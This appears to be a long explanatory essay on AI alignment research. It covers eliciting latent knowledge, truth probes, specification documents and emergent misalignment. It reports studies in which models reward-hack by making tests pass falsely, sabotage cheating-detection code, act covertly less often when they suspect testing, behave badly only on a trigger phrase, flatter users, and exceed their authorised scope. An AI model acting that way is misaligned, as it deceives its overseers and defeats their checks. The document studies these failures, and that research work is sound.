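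A complexity penalty may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, but the human simulator when it is large. The simulator has to contain a model of everything people believe and a way of drawing conclusions from it, so its size depends only on people. The translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, but this may take more parameters as the predictor grows. If the simulator takes a million parameters, and the translator takes one for every hundred variables in the predictor, the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor has more than 100 million variables.

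Penalising computation could favour a direct translator over a human simulator. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reason through the whole human network, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. This advantage could last as predictors grow, since a larger predictor does more work that the translator can reuse. However, it only helps if the training cases require difficult reasoning. In easy cases, simulating a human takes little computation, while translating a very large predictor may take a lot. Extremely hard cases don't necessarily help either. An encrypted message, for instance, might be too hard for both reporters and so favour neither. Christiano and his co-authors think a clever choice of training cases might still make the penalty work.

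The predicted video is the last thing the predictor calculates. A human simulator needs the whole video, but a direct translator could stop once the predictor had worked out where the diamond was. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later tears. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has calculated it, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated the tear. So training could penalise a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. It would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and redo the predictor's work.

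This fails if what people will believe is settled before the facts are. A more careful robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody could detect the theft. Once the camera shows a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it could show that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. Similarly, once a relaxant takes effect, a nurse's judgement may be settled before the surgeon does anything painful.

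**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so rearranging those variables would make its answers nonsense. A human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represented those in the same way. Training could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

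A human simulator could avoid this penalty by including a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it was attached to a different one. The description adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a detailed simulation of physics could have an enormous number of variables that all obey the same few laws. The direct translator for it would be complex, but the human simulator would need only a very short description to recognise it.

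A final proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that plan is probably simulating a human. But training against such comparisons might produce a reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest strategy of this kind always exists, because people need reasons beyond consistency to prefer one consistent story to another. They regard this argument as far from conclusive, and some consistency check might make honesty the easiest way to pass.

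### Can neutral questions teach a concept that depends on values?

One response to the 2021 report raises a more general doubt. Suppose an algorithm takes a yes-or-no question and examples from an easy set, where people always know the answer. It returns a reporter that is never wrong when it answers "yes" and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We can trust that answer, so we can add the case to the easy set and run the algorithm again, if necessary with a predictor trained on other sensor data. As long as we can keep finding suitable predictors, the process stops only when the easy set includes every case.

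This would be surprising because people often extend their concepts according to what they value. The response describes a paragliding event whose organisers separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified the newcomer in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. An algorithm that covered every case would have to make such choices correctly after learning only from neutral, factual answers. The response conjectures that no such algorithm can exist, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

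Several readers objected to the perfect guarantee. If each new answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 successive answers are all right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Feeding a reporter's conclusions back to it also adds no evidence beyond the original examples. These objections show that nobody should expect to run the process in practice, but the writers used it only to argue that the guarantees are implausible.

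Another reader replied more usefully that the translation need not cover every case. A reporter could recognise easy cases, solve some hard ones that have clear answers, and label the rest "ambiguous". The system could then choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe, even if nobody has decided whether a diamond taken apart and reassembled is still the same one.

The writers answer that recognising an ambiguous case may also require values. If somebody replaced a diamond with its mirror image, atom by atom, its owner would hardly mind. If a surgical robot did the same to a pet dog, the dog would seem healthy at first but then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A reporter that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have no obvious reason to treat the mirror-image dog as a special case.

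The dog example is a good reason not to rely on one broad word. But "Will the dog be able to eat?" has a clear answer, which a direct translator could give to anyone who thought to ask. The argument therefore casts doubt on learning every application of "healthy" or "in pain" from a few examples. It is much weaker evidence that a system could never learn to report whether a camera shows the real room. A system that left doubtful cases undecided would have to reject some harmless plans along with the dangerous ones.

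### Looking for truth inside language models

While this theoretical work went on, other researchers looked for something like a direct translator in existing language models. They usually train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as "true". The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

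In the guarded diamond example, such a probe is useful only if it gives the true answer when a person would get it wrong. This makes training data hard to choose, because any labels people supply are also examples of what people would say.

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took yes-or-no questions and gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$). Exactly one version is true, so a probe $p$ that measures the probability of truth should give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1. They trained the probe to minimise

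$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues also adjusted the activations so that the probe could not just detect the words "yes" and "no".

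On average, the probe answered somewhat more accurately than the models did, and it remained accurate when the prompts encouraged the models to give wrong answers. This shows that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that its output doesn't give. The result doesn't show whether the probe detects the truth or what a person would say, because the researchers used questions that people had already answered correctly.

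Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the method's loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, and let $g = 1$ if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p(x^+) = g$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - g$ makes both terms of the loss zero. The feature could be the correct answer, an expert's opinion or whether the question mentions a banana. A probe that tracks human beliefs can therefore achieve the same loss as one that tracks the truth, so the loss cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

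A linear probe can't represent every feature, so the proof doesn't show which one it will find in practice. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the text. When they inserted random words, the unsupervised probe often learned to detect those words. When they added a character's opinion of a film review, it often learned the character's opinion instead of whether the review was favourable. This experiment does separate the right answer from what someone in the text would say, but the distractions were artificially prominent. The result therefore shows that the method is unreliable, but not how often it would fail on ordinary text.

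### Models trained to be wrong on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created a closer match to the diamond case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly when it didn't. They trained probes on cases where the models answered correctly, and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". Probes that read the middle layers often recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. Some still worked on questions harder than those they were trained on.

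These experiments separate the truth from the model's output and from what one particular person would say, since the probes did not simply reproduce Bob's answers. But they can't rule out that the probes found what a competent person would say, because people could check all the answers, whereas in the diamond case even the most competent observer is wrong. The researchers also created the mistakes by training each model to switch between right and wrong answers, and a model that learned to mislead people in some other way might represent the truth differently.

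### Do truth probes carry over to new cases?

A probe for the diamond case has to work on examples unlike those it was trained on. Researchers often measure this by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

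The word "not" can cause a probe to misclassify statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements that were almost perfect from the fourth layer of a network onwards. On negated statements, however, the probes in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they classified almost all true statements as false and false ones as true. Those early probes may have detected whether a subject and a description usually go together. If so, they would classify "Paris is not in France" as true because Paris and France are closely associated. Probes in the middle layers classified negated statements well.

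More capable models seem to have less of this trouble. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones in all six topics for Llama-2-7B, a small language model. They succeeded in four topics for two somewhat stronger models, and in all six for the most capable model tested, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This gives some support to the idea that better models represent truth more uniformly. But a person would also know how negation works, so we can't tell from either study whether a probe has found the truth or a human's opinion of it.

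Probes do less well when the task changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one of seven datasets did not transfer to the others. Training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem, and the researchers couldn't construct the best direction for one task by combining directions from the rest.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general truth direction may exist despite such failures, because training may have failed to find it. They propose that models contain many truth directions, some of which work in nearly every setting and others in only one. Their main tests used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

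Ying and colleagues then tested whether the probes could detect flattery. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again, adding that the user had relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

This test bears on the third step because it separates the model's unprompted answer from a particular person's belief. The result is evidence against using a probe trained on plain facts to catch a system that tells people what they want to hear. It isn't conclusive, because a model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its estimate of the truth, in which case it isn't lying.

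In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect false statements. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because they violated this expectation. A probe that followed the truth would therefore score near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55, so they didn't consistently follow either.

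A single probe trained on all the kinds of case together performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist. But to score well on the pretending test, that probe had to treat true statements as lies, so it comes closer to measuring whether the model is meeting expectations than whether a statement is true. The diamond's owner needs to know whether it is in the vault, whatever the system was expected to say. The probe also needed labelled examples of every kind of case, and nobody can label the cases that matter most for the diamond.

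The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant may make the problem worse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on flattery before this training and 0.62 after, and other models showed a similar drop. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves flattery away from other falsehoods in the model's activations, which might help explain why chat models flatter users more.

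Finding a truth direction also doesn't show that the model uses it. When the researchers changed activations along directions that worked for one kind of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers, but changing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So even a reliable general probe might read information that has little influence on what the model does.

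All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may represent truth more uniformly, as they seem to with negation. To test the third step properly, researchers would need cases in which a model has worked out something that would mislead every human observer, and they would need a way to learn the truth later. None of these probe experiments included such cases.

### How the Center's own view changed

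In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of \$274,000.

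That November, Christiano described a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Designers would look for an explanation of *why* the predictor expects a picture of a diamond in ordinary cases, rather than translate its variables. If a new plan produced the same picture for a different reason, they would treat it as suspect. On the ward, a reading is usually calm because the patient isn't in pain, but a relaxant would produce the same reading for a different reason. Designers could flag this difference without finding a variable for pain. But a new painkiller might also work in an unfamiliar way, so they would still need some way to tell harmless differences from dangerous ones.

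By mid-2026 this approach was no longer central. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, writes that it is "mostly on the back burner". He adds that nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

The Center now concentrates on estimating how a network behaves from its internal structure, without assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Winer illustrates the idea with whole numbers up to $2^{30}$. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If we check 1,000 numbers and find 600 with +1 and 400 with −1, ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 200/1,000, or 0.2. Winer's alternative starts from a reason to expect the two scores to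 balance, and treats each check as information about that number alone, so it estimates the average as $200/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000002.

The same caution applies to a reporter that has given 1,000 honest answers. Sampling would count those answers as evidence that the next one will be honest too, but a human simulator would have given the same 1,000 answers. An estimate based on how the reporter works might distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator. However, Winer warns that a network's structure could be too well hidden for anyone to analyse after training, so the Center plans to watch the structure form during training. He also admits that the Center has recently spent very little time on what an AI should aim for, including how to reward it for making the world good rather than for making the user *think* the world is good.

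*Returning to ARC*, written later in 2026 by the Center's returning executive director, presents the new plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not. Explanations might eventually let designers base an AI's training on the causes of what people observe, such as a real diamond behind the picture. The Center has done little recent work on that idea because finding explanations at all seems likely to be the main obstacle. The director gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the plan is going to fail, the Center has a good chance of finding out within six to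 twelve months.

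## Understanding a goal and having it as one's goal

Suppose researchers could read the care system's estimate of each patient's pain from its activations. The system might still give a muscle relaxant to a patient in agony, because its goal could be calm readings. The fourth step of the five-step argument is that training can make a system aim at the variable we named.

People who argue about this step often conflate three claims. The first is that the system can say what we meant. For example, it answers yes when asked whether a paralysed patient could be in pain. The second is that it has an internal concept of what we meant, so that something in its model tracks pain and supports its predictions. The third is that this concept governs what the system does. In a person, the first two can be true without the third. A con artist can describe exactly what his victim wants, but he uses that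 knowledge to take her money.

Showing that a concept affects what a system does doesn't establish that the concept is the system's goal. A system that aims at calm readings also needs to know who is in pain, because those patients are likely to disturb the monitor. If researchers artificially raised its estimate of a patient's pain, it would act differently, perhaps by reaching for the relaxant sooner. To tell which goal the system has, researchers need cases in which reducing pain and calming the readings require different actions.

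Governing also comes in degrees. Suppose the system scores each drug by

$$w \cdot P(\text{no pain}) + (1 - w) \cdot P(\text{calm reading}),$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to pain. In the earlier example, the painkiller ended the pain with probability 0.9 and produced a calm reading with probability 0.875, while the relaxant scored 0 and 0.98. The system gives the painkiller whenever $w$ is above about 0.10. Now take a patient for whom the painkiller works only one time in ten. A calm reading then follows it with probability 0.275, and the system gives the painkiller only if $w$ is above about 0.88. A system with $w = 0.5$ would treat nearly everyone properly and paralyse the patients who are hardest to help.

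### The genie that knows

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, set out an argument that seems to make safe AI easy. We tell a superintelligent machine to fulfil our values. If it can't understand the request, it is too stupid to be dangerous, and if it can, it will do as we ask. Richard Loosemore had defended a similar argument. He thought that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a permanent dopamine drip would misunderstand too much else ever to become powerful.

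Bensinger answers that the machine may understand the request perfectly while its utility function refers to something else. Designers who want to program it to do what we mean have to write that program at the start, for an early and much less capable system that will later improve itself, so they can't consult the superintelligence it becomes. By the time the system is clever enough to know what "be friendly" means, it already has criteria for choosing its actions, and those criteria need not lead it to adopt ours.

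Part of this argument is now out of date. Language models learned to interpret ordinary requests long before anyone had built a superintelligence, so understanding no longer has to come too late, and designers can start from a system that already understands them. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has acknowledged that neither of them expected AI to become this fluent before it could match people in science generally. But a system's understanding may still have no connection to whatever chooses its actions. Bensinger had also raised this problem, arguing that a system that understands our commands still needs something that makes it carry them out in the spirit we intended.

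Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) develop that worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training adjusts a modern network's billions of numbers, a little at a time, in whatever direction makes the outputs score better, and stops when the behaviour is good enough. Nobody writes a goal into the network, and many different drives could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a tangle of drives that each happened to go along with high scores during training, and they expect it to produce strange behaviour once the system has new options. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced creatures that like sweetness and sex, and that later invented sucralose and birth control. Learning what evolution selected for does not make people want more children.

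Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to be a mess of interacting parts, with no single slot where the goal goes. What such a system eventually pursues would depend on how it resolves the conflicts among those parts. He thinks only a much more capable system would settle into something like a single aim, and by then it would not let anyone change it. So he is unimpressed by proposals to solve the diamond problem with training that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some situations.

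Critics think evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped the human brain's reward system, but each person learned their values within a lifetime, which more closely resembles training a network. This learning also looks more dependable. Somebody who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't abolish them after becoming very powerful. People blind from birth lack visual rewards, and their brains use the visual cortex for other things, yet they still develop recognisably human values, so the process can't be very delicate. Designers also choose the training data, which evolution never did.

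But all those people already had a human reward system, and designers have to find a substitute for it. Even fairly good transfer may not be enough. In a toy calculation by one critic of the evolution argument, a system that keeps 95% of its goals through each of 100 rounds of self-improvement ends up with $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of them. Neither analogy settles how large the risk is. Experiments on actual networks, which were scarce when this debate began, are better evidence.

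### Barnett's argument

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had largely removed a difficulty that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger once treated as central. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He was writing about value identification, which he took to mean producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person could. An AI that only understands our values doesn't give us this function, since it may lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to giving us one, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and read its rating.

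Barnett's case rests on what the three had written earlier. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish-granting machine throws her out of it. The wish left out her health and many other things the person valued. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because it was told only to fill a cauldron. He drew separate arrows to two jobs, getting the objective right and connecting the system to it. Barnett concludes that these writers thought both jobs were hard, and that the first now looks much easier. He holds the function to the standard of average human judgement because granting the wish in the story properly requires only the judgements its speaker would make. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he regards how to make a system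 care as an open question.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. His concern was always how to get something into an AI's preferences, as opposed to its predictions. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because an unreliable method of shaping preferences might install one simple bit of information but is far less likely to install a long and intricate message correctly.

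A third participant restated the disagreement as follows, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. If a language model already contains the intricate message, designers don't have to transmit it and need only a short instruction such as "ask the language model what is good". Someone objected that "ring a random number and ask whoever answers" is equally short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment.

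The objection is right that a short pointer to a sensible judge does not make another system obey the judge. But a language model is more useful than a stranger on the telephone, because a developer can consult it millions of times during training and use its verdicts as the training signal. Some AI companies now do roughly this.

Soares had a different complaint, that the hard part of specifying values is singling out something that remains worth having when a very powerful system pursues it. Knowing that you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre was never the hard part, in his view, and answers to ethical dilemmas give little help with what is. He granted that sufficiently careful people could specify values indirectly, by pointing to what they would conclude after long reflection, an approach called indirect normativity. But he thought a superintelligence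 pointed at a language model's imitation of people would do worse, because small flaws in the imitation would grow as the reflection went on. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that a model trained only on data from before 1990 would not come up with anything like indirect normativity if asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially.

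Barnett seems to be right that the failures in the old stories have receded. A current model asked to get a person out of a fire takes for granted that she should survive, as anyone can check. The essay *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further than Barnett did. It argues that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what their words and preferences meant, that now we can, and that most thinking about AI risk from before 2022 therefore needs re-examination. Being able to convey a preference is real progress, but it supports the claim that a system can say what we meant, while Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly predicting what would govern the system.

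Some participants doubted that the distinction makes sense for language models. Such a model outputs probabilities for the next word, and software picks a word and repeats the process. For a model in use as an assistant, predicting the helpful reply and giving it are the same event. One participant asked what evidence would show that the model only predicts our preferences and doesn't hold them. A commenter replied that they were willing to say present models do care about our preferences, but argued that what matters is whether powerful systems will care robustly. Those systems would need to have no competing aims, extend our preferences correctly to new cases, and keep to them under much stronger optimisation. Researchers can test the first two conditions on existing models without settling what "caring" is.

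### Alignment by default

Wentworth described how ordinary training might meet those conditions by luck. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he starts by imagining a physical simulation of some people, accurate to the molecule. Their values are somewhere in the simulation, but, as with the diamonds in AIXI's programs, somebody would have to find them before using them as a target. Concepts can be easier to find in trained networks. Researchers have found networks in which a single unit, or a single direction in the activations, responds to trees. Wentworth attributed this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, and gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world would also end up with a simple representation of human values.

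Wentworth then imagines that designers train such a network further on a proxy for what people want, namely records of what they clicked or approved. A network trained from scratch would have to learn some model of that proxy. But a network that already represents human values can score well by using that representation "as a proxy for our proxy", in his words, and may never learn to model how the designers collected the data.

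The data must be good enough for the system to learn that human values fit them, but contain so little information about how they were collected that the system doesn't learn to aim at the records. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

One suggestion from the debate over Barnett's argument is that what matters is how long it takes to describe a goal to somebody who already has the system's model of the world. Suppose training favours a goal that takes $k$ bits to describe in proportion to $2^{-k}$. If "free of pain" takes 20 bits and "whatever the nurse records as comfortable" takes 25, training starts out favouring the intended goal by 32 to 1. Suppose also that each goal gives a probability of 0.95 to the label it implies and 0.05 to the other. If the nurse records a paralysed patient in agony as comfortable, that label favours the nurse-based goal by 19 to 1. Two such mistakes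 favour it by 361 to 1, which more than cancels the intended goal's initial advantage. Random recording errors wouldn't change the odds, because neither goal predicts them, so the danger comes from mistakes with a pattern that the system can learn.

If the simple representation exists, Wentworth thought there was about a 10–20% chance that training would latch onto it. He gave the whole path roughly a 10% chance of working, and perhaps half that in the long run. The failure he most expected was deception, not necessarily deliberate, because developers would select systems for appearing to work. Developers would also get no warning if the method failed. If it succeeded, however, the system would pursue actual human values rather than an approximation, and people could let it design its successors without fear that each generation would magnify the last one's errors.

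According to *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell now want to understand abstraction well enough to find a good target among an AI's internal concepts, and then redirect the system's search towards it. Developers would then choose the concept deliberately instead of hoping that training picks the right one. But this requires a system whose search can be given a new target, and Soares expects the first powerful systems not to be structured that neatly. Wentworth and Lorell also say that how networks represent the structure of their environment is a wide open question. A commenter adds that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI might not form them in a usable way.

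Others now think the odds are far better than 10%. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, agarriga argues that language models are nice and somewhat naive, and that developers are basically succeeding in making them do what users intend. In *Alignment By Default?*, Cosmos Institute criticizes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It accepts the thesis as a statement about possible minds but considers it misleading about the systems companies are building. That seems fair, since the thesis doesn't specify how likely any combination is, and a network that learned from human writing doesn't get its goals at random. Still, a model would seem nice in conversation under both Wentworth's lucky outcome and his deceptive one.

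### Goals written in ordinary words

Companies have begun to state goals in prose. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a language model a list of principles, had it criticise and rewrite its own replies in light of a principle, and trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then judged which of two replies better fitted the principles, and those judgements served as the reward for further training. The principles don't define words such as "harmful", so the model relies on its own understanding of them.

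In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean. Claude uses the document to generate training examples and to rank possible replies. Anthropic also asks Claude to give broad safety priority over its other values, including its ethical judgement. Its stated reason is that training is imperfect and may have left a given model with mistaken values it doesn't know about. So Anthropic does not assume that a model which can explain the constitution will have adopted it.

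OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules and a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's own instructions take precedence over those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's take precedence over the user's. Under the Model Spec too, models should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. According to *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), interest in what character AI systems should have stems from these two documents. Anthropic researchers have also tried teaching a specification to small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and have given different copies different toy values.

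*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements of intended behaviour. It generated prompts to test each statement and used the developers' own models to judge the replies. Compliance differed by up to 20 percentage points between developers. This method tests consistency, since a model that misunderstood a rule could break it and then rate the reply as compliant.

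In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers, and gave them to 12 models. The models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed with one another, they violated the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The models acting as judges also often disagreed on whether a reply complied. The specs don't settle some cases, and people who share the word "fair" would have disagreed about them too. Much of this therefore has nothing to do with a failure to care.

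Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring whether a written rule governs action. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they taught two OpenAI models a short specification against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that a user would want, and trained them to reason about it before acting. Across 26 evaluations spanning more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

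That is a large change in behavior, and it extended to situations the training had not covered. Unfortunately, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the concept "somebody is checking" rather than the concept "covert".

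### Training that moves more than anyone intended

A written constitution would be unlikely to work if training could instill only narrow habits. One series of experiments suggests that training can change something much broader, although the evidence comes from a case in which the change was in the wrong direction.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to relieve boredom. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they call misaligned. For instance, it proposed enslaving humans or suggested that a bored user take a dangerous dose of medicine.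 The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a class on computer security. The assistant's outputs were identical with and without that explanation, so the model can't have changed merely because it learned to write flawed code. The two cases differed in whether writing the code betrayed the user, and the model must have represented that difference in some way to respond to it.

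The effect can also stay hidden from anyone who tests the model without knowing what triggers it. When the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.1% of questions without the phrase. With the phrase, it gave them more often than the models trained without a trigger.

Other teams have reproduced the result with different kinds of bad conduct. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used bad medical, risky financial and reckless extreme sports advice. They obtained misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, in some cases from models with only half a billion parameters. The problem seems to be worse in more capable models. The 2026 *Nature* version of the original study gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a stronger model than GPT-4o. Owain Evans, who directs the group behind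 the study, also discusses the vulnerability of stronger models in an interview with Qureshi (2026).

The natural interpretation is that the models already had a general concept of bad conduct, and that training shifted their behaviour toward it. Two studies of model internals support this. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in one misaligned model's activations. Removing the same direction from models trained on other bad advice also made their misaligned answers much rarer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder and found that the most influential feature responded strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a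 misaligned model suppressed them. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its normal behaviour.

A network can fit bad medical advice by learning to give bad advice in medicine alone, or by becoming worse in general. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) reports that the general change fits the data with a smaller adjustment to the network, which would explain why training produces it. It also reports that the researchers could get the narrow change only by penalising any change outside medicine. This is Wentworth's mechanism with a bad concept in place of a good one. The network already had a compact representation that suited the data, and training used it.

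However, the feature found at OpenAI suggests a somewhat different account, in which the model may have learned which character to play. Human writing is full of villains, and a villain who sabotages someone's code would probably also give alarming answers about ruling the world. If the model did learn a character, training moved it towards a type of person, and its concept of badness, if it has one, mattered only because such people are bad. The two accounts are hard to tell apart, but they have different implications for the care system. A concept of harm would apply to nerve blocks and drugs that no author has described, whereas learning to play a stock character might not determine what the model does in those cases.

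Most of this evidence also consists of what models say. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what a model does. They let it learn to cheat on real programming tasks, for example by making the tests report success without solving the problem. Around the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on software for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Such a model can reliably say what its makers meant, but something else governs part of what it does.

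The most effective remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. As with the class on computer security, the model learned something different from the same behaviour once it no longer counted as wrong. This is the best evidence so far that concepts a model already has can shape what it becomes through training. Qureshi's interview with Evans discusses the more hopeful possibility that good behaviour may generalise in the same way. The constitutions depend on this, but the experiments on bad conduct don't show that good behaviour generalises as easily as bad.

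### A model that exceeded its authority

In September 2026, Reuters described a failure in a far more capable system in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A system's scope is the set of actions, tools and computers that the people in charge have permitted it to use. On the ward, it might include changing the dose of an approved drug but not ordering a new one.

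Since 2025, the company's written goals for its models, set out in the Model Spec, have included acting within an agreed scope of autonomy and sharing with the user an understanding of which sub-goals, side effects and costs are acceptable. Either the model lacked a concept that matched this passage, or it had one but did not always act on it.

Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by the failure rate, but they might by the pattern of failures. A model with a poor grasp of permission should make mistakes in both directions, avoiding some actions it was allowed to take and taking some it wasn't. If it oversteps only where that helps to finish the task, then finishing the task is probably outweighing a boundary that the model recognises. One-sided errors might also come from a concept of permission that is consistently too broad, so researchers would need a second test. They could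 give a fresh copy of the model a record of the actions, without the task, and ask which ones went beyond the instructions. If the model overstepped 50 times and the fresh copy identifies 48 of those cases, then the model has the concept and either acted against it or failed to apply it. To decide between those two, researchers would have to probe the model's activations for the concept at the moment of the action, and probe results are uncertain.

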